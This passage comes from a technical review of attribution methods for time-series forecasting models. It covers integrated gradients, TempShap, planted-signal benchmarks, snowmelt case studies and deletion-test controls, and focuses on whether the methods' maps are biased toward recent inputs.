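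The one-step forecast has an advantage for studying recency that they do not discuss. It uses only older readings, so in a stationary series it is equally accurate at every lag, provided the series extends far enough back. The latest reading therefore gets no extra credit for lacking a newer neighbour, whereas it would if each reading were estimated by regression on the readings either side of it. The auto-relevance function is still a leave-one-out method, however, so it gives near-duplicates little credit. If a forecaster averages two readings with a correlation of 0.9 and each is filled from the other, the two scores add up to only 10% of the forecast's variance.

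In the simplest test, each value was 0.4 times the previous one minus 0.5 times the one three steps back, plus noise. Both functions gave their largest values to lags 1 and 3 for a classical model and for an LSTM with nine inputs. On a nonlinear series built from lags 1, 12 and 13, the largest values for a convolutional network were at those three lags.

The first test is easier than it looks, because neighbouring values have a correlation of only 0.42 and values two steps apart are almost uncorrelated. It shows that the functions can find the right lags, but not that they can do so when neighbouring values are nearly the same. The airline passenger data also made the task easier, because Cardenas and colleagues first took differences between successive months and between years, which removes most of the smooth movement.

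On that series, the classical model's main lags were 1, 12 and 13, and a neural network's also included lag 9. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that the network forecasts less well, although their appendix lists a lower test error for it (0.51 against 0.57). They warn that a poor forecaster fills the gaps with poor values and may produce misleading results. This makes recency harder to check, because a network that relies too much on the last reading would also fill each gap with roughly the reading before it.

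### Attributing to trend and season

Another response is to divide credit among components of the series instead of time steps. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) extend integrated gradients to components such as the series' frequencies or its trend and seasonality. The path from the baseline then runs through these components instead of the readings, and the method rebuilds the series at each point on the path.

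They applied the method to the foundation model TimesFM, using 512 points of an artificial series with an exponential trend and a seasonal wave. For the next time step, the method attributed 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the season, close to their true values. Further ahead, the forecast's error grew from 0.2 to 2.14, mostly because the model underestimated the trend by 21%, while the seasonal part was off by only 5.1%. A map of attributions over time steps would not show this weakness in the model.

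Ordinary integrated gradients for the same task highlighted mostly the last few points. Part of that emphasis probably comes from the baseline of zero. The trend rises from 1 to about 7.5 over the window, so even a forecaster that weighted all points equally would have about 46% of its trend attribution in the window's last quarter.

The two maps are closely related. Write each reading as a trend part $m_\ell$ plus a seasonal part $s_\ell$, and let $\bar g_\ell$ be the average gradient at lag $\ell$ along the path. With a zero baseline, the attributions are

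$$\text{trend: } \sum_\ell m_\ell\,\bar g_\ell, \qquad \text{season: } \sum_\ell s_\ell\,\bar g_\ell$$

These are the same gradients that ordinary integrated gradients use, multiplied by the parts of each reading instead of the whole. Adding up the products over the window gives one total for each component instead of a value for each lag, which removes both the arbitrary division between neighbours and any evidence of recency. If a forecaster only repeated the last reading, the method would credit trend and season with whatever each contributed to that reading. One step ahead, those amounts would be close to the true contributions, so an accurate split at that horizon doesn't show that the model has learned either component.

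## Planted signals, known physical memory and the profiles of real forecasters

Formulas can show how an attribution method could mislead, but testing whether it does so on a trained network requires knowing in advance which lags matter. Researchers therefore either plant the informative lags in artificial data or choose a physical system whose memory they roughly understand, such as a river fed by melting snow.

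### What a known answer can settle

Suppose each reading in a 24-step window is independent noise with a variance of 1, and the value to forecast is the reading at lag 20 plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The smallest possible squared error is 0.25. A network that doesn't use lag 20 can't get below 1.25, because no other reading contains information about the target. If a trained network has an error of 0.30, it has captured 95% of the signal and must be using lag 20, so a map that peaks at lag 1 is wrong because of a fault in the method. If the error is 1.25, the network has not learned the signal, and a peak at lag 1 may accurately show what it does instead. The moving-box test of recurrent classifiers used the same logic, and its result for the early box was uninformative because the LSTM did no better than chance there.

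Correlation between readings weakens the inference a little. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, a network that uses only lag 19 can reach an error of 0.44, so a map that peaks at lag 19 might be right. Using only the latest reading, lag 1, still leaves an error of 1.23, so a good forecast rules out a network that does this.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package for building such tests. It adds a short feature, such as a peak or a burst of oscillation, to a background of noise, random walk or seasonal movement, and records where the feature lies. It then scores attribution maps against that record, for example by the share of total attribution that falls inside the feature's true location. Baer built the package for classifiers, so anyone testing a forecaster has to write the rule that makes future values depend on the feature. Scoring early and late features separately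 would also help in testing for recency, since an average over random positions can hide a method that fails only on early ones.

Baer warns that the logic breaks down if the data contain an unintended shortcut. For example, suppose one class has a positive pulse and the other an oscillation, and the analyst standardises each series separately. A pulse that averages 1.5 over 30 of 100 steps raises the series mean by 0.45, so standardising pushes the rest of the series below zero. With background noise of variance 1, the average of 30 background readings then identifies the class about nine times in ten. A classifier could therefore identify the class from the end of the series without using the pulse. Its attribution map would correctly peak at the latest readings, but the test would count this as an error.

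Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee that a network responds to its inputs correctly. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe chaotic convection, and it explained 99.99% of the variance. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true sensitivity of each forecast to each variable. The network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physics in the regions where it forecast best. The inputs were three variables at a single moment, so the experiment didn't test attributions across lags. It still limits what we can conclude from a planted signal, because an accurate network must use the planted lag but its gradient there may have the wrong size or sign.

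No single reference suits every method. Higgs and colleagues derived a separate one for each family of methods from the same equations. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input were almost uncorrelated when signs were taken into account. A planted test avoids most of this difficulty because it checks only where the attribution falls.

### Planted lags in TempShap

TempShap, the sampling method of Zhao and colleagues, treats each cell of the input window, meaning one variable at one time step, as a player in the Shapley calculation. For example, 14 weather variables over 24 hourly steps give 336 players. The method replaces the value in a masked cell with that variable's training mean. The payoff is the negative squared error of one predicted value, so a cell receives credit when revealing it makes the forecast more accurate.

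The method samples random orders for revealing the cells and averages the result for each order with the result for its reverse. This cancels the sampling noise from interactions between pairs of cells. A linear forecaster with a squared-error payoff has no interactions among three or more cells, so a single pair of orders gives the exact values.

In the main planted test, the windows had 24 steps and eight variables. One variable affected the target only at positions 8 to 11, and another only at positions 16 to 19, counting from 0 at the oldest step. Zhao and colleagues trained a small LSTM on these data. The two variables' profiles peaked at the planted positions, with centres of 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. A method that favoured recent inputs would have moved both centres later, but the second moved earlier.

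Both errors point towards the middle of the window, position 11.5. A thin layer of attribution spread evenly over all the steps would have this effect. If a fraction $q$ of the profile is even and the rest lies on the planted steps, the centre moves to

$$(1-q)\times\text{planted centre} + q \times 11.5$$

The two results imply $q$ values of about 10% and 8%, so the test roughly measures how much this method flattens a profile whose true shape is known.

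Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with slightly narrower planted bands, far fewer sampled orders and several rival methods. The true centres were 9 and 17. TempShap gave estimates of 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, which changes one cell at a time and records how the forecast changes, gave 9.4 and 15.2. GroupSegment-SHAP, which first merges variables and time steps into groups, gave 13.0 and 11.5 because its groups could not separate the two variables. Its profile was flat even though the network depended on two narrow bands.

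A smaller test had six time steps and two variables, giving 12 cells and 4,096 combinations, few enough to calculate every Shapley value exactly. The target was the average of one variable at positions 2 and 3, plus noise. The exact and sampled calculations both gave a centre of 2.54, close to the planted 2.5. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a completely flat profile over six steps would also have a centre of 2.5. The stronger evidence for the method is that cells without a signal received almost no attribution and that the sampled values ranked the cells in nearly the same order as the exact values.

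The artificial readings were independent from one step to the next, so the attribution did not have to divide credit for shared information between neighbouring steps. In smooth series such as electricity load, neighbouring steps do share information. The earlier check against DLinear's closed form used real data, but only on a linear model.

### Mean positions on three real data sets

Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to three public data sets: hourly weather from Jena in Germany, the hourly electricity transformer data ETTh1, and daily exchange rates. They trained an LSTM, a small transformer and DLinear on each, with 24 input steps and 24 forecast steps. The table gives the mean position of the attribution, again counted from the oldest step. An even spread would give 11.5, and a forecaster that used only the latest reading would give 23.

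| Data set | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena weather | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| ETTh1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

None of the nine forecasters comes near 23. The LSTM has the most recent profile on two data sets and the transformer on the third, so the results do not support the idea that recurrent networks always rely more on recent inputs.

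The exact order of the architectures within a row is not very reliable, because each figure comes from one training run and the choice of method moves the figures by about as much as the architectures differ. When Zhao and colleagues filled hidden cells with random draws from the data instead of the mean, the LSTM's position on Jena rose by 1.4. With conditional replacement on exchange rates, the LSTM's profile went from the most recent of the three to the least recent. Scoring the share of variance explained instead of each squared error gave DLinear the most recent profile on ETTh1.

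### How much the flatness means

Averaging absolute values could flatten a profile by itself. If a lag has no effect but its estimated attribution scatters around zero with standard deviation $s$, its average magnitude is about $0.8s$ instead of zero. Suppose a forecaster uses only the latest of 24 readings, with an attribution of 1, and the estimates at the other 23 lags scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2. The latest reading gets only 21% of the profile, and the mean position falls from 23 to 13.6, which is within the range in the table.

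The measured noise is much smaller than this. Zhao and colleagues repeated the estimation with eight sets of random orders and compared the results with a run that used four times as many. In eight of the nine cases, the average profile differed from the reference by about 2% of its mass or less, and the total magnitude, which more noise would have inflated, differed by less than 1%. In the ninth case, the transformer for exchange rates, the difference was 16%. The three DLinear profiles contain no sampling noise, and they are among the flattest. The noise floor therefore explains little of the flatness, except perhaps for the exchange-rate transformer.

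A network's own weights can add a similar floor, because weights of opposite sign on neighbouring hours mostly cancel in the forecast but add up in an average of magnitudes. More sampling would not remove this floor.

The payoff is a less serious concern than it may seem. TempShap's scores explain how the inputs reduced the error, which requires knowing what happened afterwards, rather than why the network made its forecast. For a linear forecaster, though, the two are closely related. Let $q_\ell$ be the change in the forecast when lag $\ell$ is revealed, $e_0$ the error with everything masked and $e$ the error of the actual forecast. Averaging any order with its reverse gives

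$$\phi_\ell = q_\ell\,(e_0 + e)$$

Every lag in a window has the same multiplier. In the load example from the first section, lags 1, 2 and 24 contributed 1, 0 and 4 megawatts to a forecast of 55, and the baseline forecast was 50. If the actual load is 56, the baseline's error is 6 and the forecast's error is 1. Multiplying each contribution by the sum of these errors, 7, gives scores of 7, 0 and 28, which add up to the reduction in squared error from 36 to 1. Lag 1 still has 20% of the credit. In the average, only the weighting of different windows changes, which fits the small shifts Zhao and colleagues saw when they explained the forecast instead.

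Averaging over horizons is a stronger reason for caution. Each profile averages all 24 horizons, and on the two hourly data sets 24 steps are exactly one day. The seasonal-naive rule, averaged the same way, has a perfectly flat profile over the last 24 lags, with a mean position of 11.5. Simply copying the previous day's values would therefore produce the near-even profiles seen on Jena and ETTh1. Plotting TempShap's separate values for each horizon would show whether this is the explanation.

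A flat profile over a 24-hour window shows that the network does not concentrate on the last few hours, but it does not show whether the network would concentrate on the last day if it received a week of data.

Exchange rates have no daily cycle that could explain the flat profile. They behave roughly like a random walk, for which the best forecast repeats the latest rate at every horizon. A good forecaster should therefore have a mean position near 23, but DLinear's is 11.5. If it averaged all 24 days of a random walk, its squared error over horizons 1 to 24 would be 60% higher than the best possible. The flat profile may therefore reflect a network that relies too little on recent values.

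### Planted pulses and decoys

TempShap's planted bands always lay in the same place. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a benchmark closer to a real series. Each window has four variables over 96 steps, and the task is to forecast the next 24. Every variable has its own level, scale and daily pattern, plus background waves that have no effect on the future. With a probability of one half, a variable also contains an event that changes its future, either a pulse of 6 steps or a ramp of 24. A third version adds a decoy, which is a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same variable.

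They designed the benchmark partly to test their own forecaster, IB-Forecast, which removes the level, scale and a learned seasonal pattern from each window, then splits what remains into patches. A gate network opens or closes each patch. Only open patches feed the final calculation, so the gates serve as the explanation. A penalty, the information bottleneck, limits how much passes through them.

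Each map's score in the table is the probability that it ranks a planted point above an unplanted one, so 0.5 is chance. Occlusion, saliency and integrated gradients explain the same trained IB-Forecast model. PatchDecomp and the Temporal Fusion Transformer are separate forecasters with built-in explanations.

| Map | Pulse | Pulse and decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
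| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion of patches | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Saliency | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

Gradients did reasonably well on the pulses. IB-Forecast has no recurrent chain, so the failures of saliency on LSTMs may have been due more to the LSTMs' recurrence than to gradients in general. However, the scores pool events of all ages, so a method that missed only the oldest pulses could score the same as one whose errors were spread evenly.

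The decoy shows how a planted answer can differ from the inputs a network uses. Zheng and colleagues say PatchDecomp scored lower because its forecaster uses the decoy. If so, a faithful map should mark the decoy, even though doing so lowers its benchmark score. PatchDecomp also forecast better, with a squared error of about 0.16 on the pulses against 0.30 for IB-Forecast. Noise and background waves obscure the clean pulse too, so the best possible forecaster would probably give the decoy some weight.

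IB-Forecast's behaviour depended on the strength of its penalty. At 0.1 its gates mostly rejected the decoy, but at 0.02 they selected it and the score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 for the benchmark but 0.02 for seven of their eight real data sets, so the good result on the decoy doesn't apply to the models for those seven.

The ramp's label is also too broad. The benchmark counts all 24 steps as informative, but the future depends only on how far the ramp rose, which a network can work out from a few points. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason every method scored poorly there.

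On real ETTh1 data, with four days of hourly input and a four-day forecast, the gates favoured the oldest patch, at lags 85 to 96, and the most recent ones. With 14% of the patches open, the squared error was only about 2% higher than with all of them open. Zheng and colleagues interpret the pattern as daily structure. A daily cycle alone would not favour the fourth day back over the three days after it, so the network may instead be comparing the two ends of the window to measure a trend.

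Those gates give an incomplete time profile, because readings can also affect the forecast by two routes that bypass them. Every reading affects the window's level and scale, which the model restores at the end. The gate network also takes all the patches as input before selecting which to open, so a closed patch can change the forecast by changing the selection.

### Snowmelt as a physical check

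Hydrologists know roughly how long weather continues to affect the flow of some rivers. Snow that falls in November may not reach the river until May, whereas rain from a summer shower passes through within days. *NeuralHydrology* (Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, 2019) used this knowledge, rather than a planted signal, to check an LSTM that predicts daily river discharge from the previous 365 days of weather.

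Kratzert and colleagues trained one small network for a basin where 56% of precipitation falls in freezing temperatures, and another for a basin without snow. On about 13 years of unseen data, the networks captured 76% and 72% of the variance in discharge. For each day, they computed integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which is the training mean for standardised inputs. They added up the attributions of the five weather variables at each time step and found the oldest step at which this sum changed by more than 0.002 from one day to the next. The distance back to that step is the number of days of influence.

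| Basin | Time of year | Days of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Snow-fed | Melt season, April to early June | 140–150 |
| Snow-fed | Mid-July to late October | under 10–20 |
| Snow-free | July to early October | 10–15 |
| Snow-free | Peak of the wet season | about 120 |

The first two rows are the most useful because they share the same network, attribution method and window length. If vanishing gradients or a bias in the method limited every attribution map to the last few weeks, the influence could not reach back 150 days in spring. The short reach in late summer therefore probably reflects how the network uses the weather at that time of year. This matches the physics, since the snow has gone by then and evaporation removes much of the rain.

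In the snow-free basin, influence also reached back about 120 days, through water that the ground stores in the wet season. A long reach alone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned about snow. The timing is better evidence, because the reach grows through the winter and falls sharply when the melt ends.

Kratzert and colleagues also found that the activity of some memory cells in the snow-fed network followed the amount of stored snow, as estimated by a conventional hydrological model. In the example they plotted, precipitation increased the value of one such cell and sunshine reduced it, both only at temperatures around or below freezing. This makes it more plausible that the long attributions show a real memory.

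The number of days needs more care than the seasonal contrast, because a fixed threshold makes the reach depend on the size of the attributions as well as their spread over time. If the daily changes shrank by 5% for each extra day of lag in every season, they would stay above 0.002 for 90 days when they started at 0.2, 45 days when they started at 0.02, and 13 days when they started at 0.004. A general fall in attribution during low flow could therefore shorten the measured reach even if the profile kept its shape, though the fall would have to be about fiftyfold to produce most of the contrast. A share of total attribution, such as the $R_k$ of the first section, would avoid the problem.

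The measure also shows how far back the influence extends, not where it is centred, so a profile with a sharp peak yesterday and a faint tail back to November would still count as 150 days.

Kratzert and colleagues suggest that the network uses the whole winter to predict discharge during the melt. That fits early April, when 145 days back is mid-November, near the start of the snow season. By early June, 145 days back is only mid-January. If the network still used the whole winter, the reach should have kept growing, but it stayed level. Some of the early snow may have melted by then, or the LSTM's memory or the threshold may limit the reach to about 150 days. Replacing the November and December weather with average values and checking whether the June forecast changes would help distinguish these explanations.

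A later comparison suggests that the seasonal pattern does not depend on integrated gradients. In *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, Ley, Bormann and Casper (2023) applied six methods, including saliency, integrated gradients and two that change the inputs, to one network for the lowland Ems basin in Germany. With all six, the attributions reached back a short time in the wet spring and further in summer and autumn. The number of days varied between methods, so the seasonal comparison is more trustworthy than any single count.

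### When the latest discharge is an input

The network of Kratzert and colleagues received only weather data. Without recent discharge readings, it had to reconstruct the water stored in the basin from months of rain, snow and temperature. Most of the forecasters in the earlier sections do receive recent values of the series they predict.

A simple model of a basin shows how much this matters. Let today's discharge $Q_t$ be 98% of yesterday's plus 2% of today's rain $r_t$. The same rule has two forms:

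$$Q_t = 0.98\,Q_{t-1} + 0.02\,r_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} 0.02 \times 0.98^k\, r_{t-k}$$

A forecaster given only rain needs the last 114 days to cover 90% of the weights. A forecaster also given yesterday's discharge needs just two values, neither older than yesterday. The profiles differ this much even though the river's memory and the accuracy are the same in both cases.

Recent studies that include the target's own past among the inputs show a similar shift. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation*, trained a transformer on a year of daily weather and soil moisture across the United States to forecast soil moisture up to 46 days ahead. During the onset of sudden droughts, integrated gradients gave past soil moisture about ten times the attribution of any weather variable. The influence of past soil moisture lasted 16 days on average,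 and longer where the soil is usually wetter, while that of temperature lasted about nine days.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues note that the effect of past rain is "largely transferred" to soil moisture. Rain still mattered separately in mountains and snowy regions, where water can arrive by routes not yet reflected in soil moisture. The 16 days therefore measure how long past soil moisture affects the forecast when newer soil moisture and the weather are also available, not how long rain affects the soil.

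*A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026) reports the same effect in monthly data. Contrary to its developers' expectations, the Shapley values did not rank precipitation among the most influential inputs for soil wetness. The paper attributes this to the previous month's soil wetness, which already contains the accumulated rain. For daily river flow, *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (2026) likewise lists past discharge and short-term changes in runoff among the most important inputs, along with the season.

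In a model that receives recent target values, an attribution peak at recent time steps can accurately reflect what the network uses, and the data can justify that use, even when the physical cause is months old. A second model trained without those values is better suited to finding out how long the weather matters, although its attribution map will not explain the first model.

The length of the window can also change the profile without improving the forecasts. *Rethinking deep learning* (2025) compares models that forecast the amount of water stored on land. With 12 months of input, a Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention declined for older months, but with 15 or 18 months it shifted towards them. An LSTM's Shapley values for older months also rose slightly. Neither network became significantly more accurate with the longer windows, and for most window lengths neither beat a linear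 model. There is little sign that the older months held information the shorter windows lacked.

*Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) gives a more favourable account of long windows. Lengthening the input hardly changed an LSTM's accuracy, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer appeared to learn more from distant data and gave high attention weights to the same time of year in previous years. The paper presents this as direct proof that the model uses those patterns. Attention weights can't prove that, for the reasons given earlier, and the model could also produce the match in dates by recognising the season. Accuracy fell when the window reached five years, but that window also nearly halved the number of training sequences, so the drop doesn't show that the oldest years were useless.

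## Deletion tests, randomised networks and the controls that recency requires

Planted pulses and melting snow give an outside standard for judging an attribution map. Most forecasting models in use have no such standard, so analysts usually test the map on the model itself. They replace the inputs that the map ranks highest and measure how the forecast changes.

### Deleting and restoring inputs

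A deletion test replaces inputs one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and tracks how far the forecast moves. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the inputs in the same order. The load forecaster from the first section, $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.4x_{24}$, had readings of 52, 50 and 60, a baseline of 50 and a forecast of 55. The table gives the cumulative change in its forecast, in megawatts, after each deletion.

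| Order of deletion | One input | Two inputs | Three inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients: lags 24, 1, 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Saliency: lags 1, 24, 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Random order, on average | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Latest first: lags 1, 2, 24 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |

In the insertion test, adding inputs in the order given by integrated gradients raises the forecast from 50 to 54 after one input and to 55 after two.

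Integrated gradients do best because each attribution equals the change that the test measures. This makes the result circular, as it was for marginal values in the loan-default experiment of Chen and colleagues. Saliency does worse because it measures the effect of small changes, and the test uses large ones.

Some tests measure the change in the forecast's error instead of the change in the forecast itself. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), for example, replaces the highest-ranked cells with mean values and measures how much the prediction loss increases. Both are worth recording because deleting the latest reading may change the forecast a lot without raising the average error, in which case the model relies on that reading but gains no accuracy from it.

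### Why an exact map can score badly

Besides planting pulses, Zheng and colleagues ran two such tests on real data. The first deleted the top-ranked inputs, and the second kept only those inputs and deleted the rest. They divided each change in the forecast by the change from masking everything, then subtracted the second result from the first, so a good map should score close to 1. They used as many top-ranked inputs from every map as IB-Forecast's gates selected, which was 14% of the window on ETTh1, 17% on ETTm1 and 20% on weather.

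| Map | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion of patches | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| DLinear's own weights | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Random selection | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 |

The attributions in the fourth row are for DLinear's own forecasts, and those in the other rows are for IB-Forecast's. DLinear's map is exact, yet it scores only 0.39 on ETTh1. Zheng and colleagues conclude that DLinear spreads its dependence over the whole window.

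A high score requires a forecaster that depends mainly on a few inputs, as well as an accurate map. If every input contributed equally and in the same direction, deleting 14% of them would move the forecast 14% of the way, and keeping only 14% would leave it 86% short. Even a perfect map would then score −0.72, slightly worse than the random selection in the table. The score therefore favours maps of a forecaster that relies on its last few readings. Scores can be compared between maps of the same model, but not between models.

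### The jump beside the forecast origin

Mean masking is least realistic at the end of the window, the part that a recency test must examine. Suppose the load has risen steadily to 68, 69 and then 70 megawatts, the training mean is 50, and the model extrapolates linearly, forecasting $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 = 71$, where $x_1$ is the latest value and $x_2$ the one before it.

Replacing lag 1 with the mean gives a forecast of $2 \times 50 - 69 = 31$, a change of 40 megawatts. Replacing lags 1 and 2 gives 50, a change of only 21. Deleting more information nearly halves the change because of where the artificial jump falls. The first replacement creates a jump from 69 to 50 between lags 2 and 1. The second moves the jump to between lags 3 and 2, and this forecaster doesn't use lag 3. A replacement based on the earlier readings would have put 70 at lag 1 and left the forecast unchanged.

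Masking a stretch in the middle of the window also creates jumps at its edges, but the real readings after it still give the forecaster the current level and slope. Masking the last steps removes both and makes the load appear to collapse just before the forecast origin. A large response may then mean that the forecaster depends on recent readings, or only that it reacts strongly to a collapse that never occurs in the data.

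Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They fill deleted values with either the model's seasonal profile at the window's current level or the window mean, and they hold the window's mean and standard deviation at their original values. Without the second step, replacing one reading in a forecaster with a scaling layer would change the scaled value of every other reading. However, holding these statistics fixed excludes any influence that a reading has through the level or scale. In a forecaster that subtracts the last value and adds it back, holding that offset fixed could hide most of the dependence on lag 1.

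### TempShap's rankings under two replacement rules

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the replacement matters. They ranked the input cells on 24 test windows and then deleted them from 24 other windows, a tenth of the cells at a time. Let $U_j$ be the accuracy left after step $j$, scaled so that the full input scores 1 and a fully masked input scores 0. Their score gives more weight to early losses:

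$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j)$$

A ranking scores 1 if it destroys all the accuracy in the first step and 0.13 if the accuracy survives until the last step.

Three training runs for each of the nine forecasters gave 27 comparisons. The table gives the median score and the number of runs in which each ranking beat leave-one-out. The conditional replacements are expected values under a joint normal distribution fitted to the training windows.

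| Ranking | Mean masking: score | Wins | Conditional replacement: score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, signed | 0.931 | 26 | 0.097 | 11 |
| Shapley values, magnitudes | 0.901 | 16 | 0.269 | 21 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 16 | 0.212 | 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | – | 0.216 | – |

Under mean masking, the signed Shapley ranking did best in 26 of 27 runs. A positive value here means that a cell reduces the error, so the ranking deletes the helpful cells first and leaves the harmful ones. On the Jena weather data, DLinear's average score was 1.95 with this ranking and 0.90 with leave-one-out. A score that far above 1 means that the partly masked input produced worse forecasts than no input.

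That success is weak evidence about time profiles, because they average magnitudes and discard the signs. Ranking by magnitude is closer to a profile, and it beat leave-one-out in only 16 runs under mean masking.

Under conditional replacement, the signed ranking lost its advantage and the ranking by magnitude did best. All the scores fell, because much of the information in the deleted cells could be recovered from the remaining ones. The signed ranking's median was 0.097. A value below 0.13 is possible only if the filled-in windows gave slightly better forecasts, on a weighted average, than the real ones.

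The reversal may have occurred because Zhao and colleagues computed the Shapley values with mean masking and did not recompute them for the second test, so the rankings matched only the first test's deletion method. A poor replacement model doesn't explain the reversal. The fitted distribution predicted the deleted cells worse than their training means did in 22 of 72 checks on ETTh1, but this never happened on the other two data sets, where the signed ranking still won only 5 of 18 runs.

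Deletion and insertion scores for image explanations also depend on the perturbation used, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explanations under more than one kind. For time-series classifiers, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a protocol that ranks the patches once and can then delete them under any of three replacement rules. Tests of forecasting models could use the same design, which keeps the attribution map fixed and shows whether its advantage depends on the replacement rule.

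### A sales forecaster and its random control

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* reports deletion and insertion tests for a convolutional network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. The tests used 30 series chosen at random from the 174,685 on which the network was trained. Each test compares the curve for the attribution order with that for a random order. The average gap was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both were statistically significant ($p < 0.001$ and $p < 0.01$). Repeating the analysis with five random backgrounds for the attribution method gave similar gaps.

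The gaps varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution order would do worse than random for about one series in five in the deletion test and one in four in the insertion test. The paper therefore claims faithfulness for the population of series, not for each one.

The tests also seem to evaluate the gradient-based Shapley estimator that the paper uses for its maps over time, not its main method. The main method reveals named groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order. The tests instead rank individual positions, and their results depend on the estimator's random background.

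The random control is the main limitation for recency. Suppose a forecaster applies exponential smoothing with a rate of 0.3 to 90 daily readings, all equally far above the baseline. Deleting the latest nine days removes 96% of the readings' combined effect on the forecast, while deleting nine random days removes 10% on average. Averaged over the whole test, the latest-first order removes 97% and the random order 51%. Deleting the latest days first uses no information about the model, yet it beats random order by a wide margin. The sales tests cannot show whether the attribution map did better than this rule.

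### Latest first as a standard control

A deletion test of a forecaster should therefore include a control that deletes lags in a fixed order, starting with lag 1, then lag 2, and so on. It should use the same replacement values and number of deletions as the test of the attribution map. This control adds little computation because it needs no attributions.

Published tests appear not to use a fixed order in time as a control. The usual control is a random order, which Zheng and colleagues use, as do Ismail and colleagues in their classifier benchmark. Li and colleagues add the bottom-ranked lags as a control, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* adds the reversed ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared several rankings, but none was a fixed order in time. The omission matters most for methods like NVExplain, because its formula largely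 fixes the order in advance and that could explain its high pass rates.

If deleting values in the map's order changes the forecast clearly faster than deleting the latest values first, the map must contain information beyond the general importance of recent values. An accurate map of the seasonal-naive rule at horizon 1 would pass easily, because the latest-first order reaches lag 24 only after 23 deletions that don't change the forecast. If the two orders tie, the map may be correct for a forecaster that uses only the latest values, or it may be a decaying curve that the method would produce for any model. In either case, the test gives no reason to prefer the map to the latest-first order.

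Latest-first deletion removes a single continuous block, whereas the points an attribution map ranks highest may be scattered. The shape of the deleted region affects the result. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared two deletion tests on time-series classifiers. One replaced the highest-ranked points individually, and the other replaced a connected stretch around the top-ranked point. The methods that did best in the first test scored comparatively low in the second. Deleting blocks of the same length at random positions would separate the effect of the latest-first block's shape from the effect of its position.

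Tests should also cover the bottom of the ranking. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, found that the usual deletion test misleads on time series if it ignores the inputs with low attributions. For a map with a recent peak, this means deleting all the old inputs with low attributions at once and checking that the forecast doesn't change. Deleting them together would reveal small contributions that add up to a large one, as they can in the volatility model.

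### A second network trained for missing inputs

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to run the deletions on a network trained on data with gaps. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* for recommender systems, which also predict from a sequence of past events. They trained one copy of each network on complete histories to produce the attributions, and a second copy with 5% of the events blanked out at random to run the deletions on.

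They sorted each user's events by attribution, divided them into about 20 groups, and masked one group at a time, recording the probe's predicted probability of the correct outcome. Their score is the correlation across groups between average attribution and that probability, so −1 is ideal. For a convolutional network, integrated gradients scored between −0.91 and −0.97 in all three settings, while random attributions scored close to zero.

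Integrated gradients gave a flat time profile on KuaiRand-1k, where the task is to predict whether a user will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. On MovieLens-1M, where the task is to predict the next film, the profile had a pronounced spike in the final ten events. The method and the type of network were the same, so neither produces a recent spike automatically. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the profiles reflect the structure of the tasks.

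That is plausible, but the probe gives it less support than the scores suggest. On MovieLens, each group holds ten of 200 events. The probe was trained with a similar proportion of events missing, but they were blanked independently, so the latest ten would all be missing in only about one in ten trillion training sequences. The correlation could also depend mostly on one or two groups, because a single group with a very high attribution and a large drop in probability can bring it close to −1 whatever the order of the rest. A latest-first ranking might score well on MovieLens for the same reason, but the benchmark's only control is random attributions.

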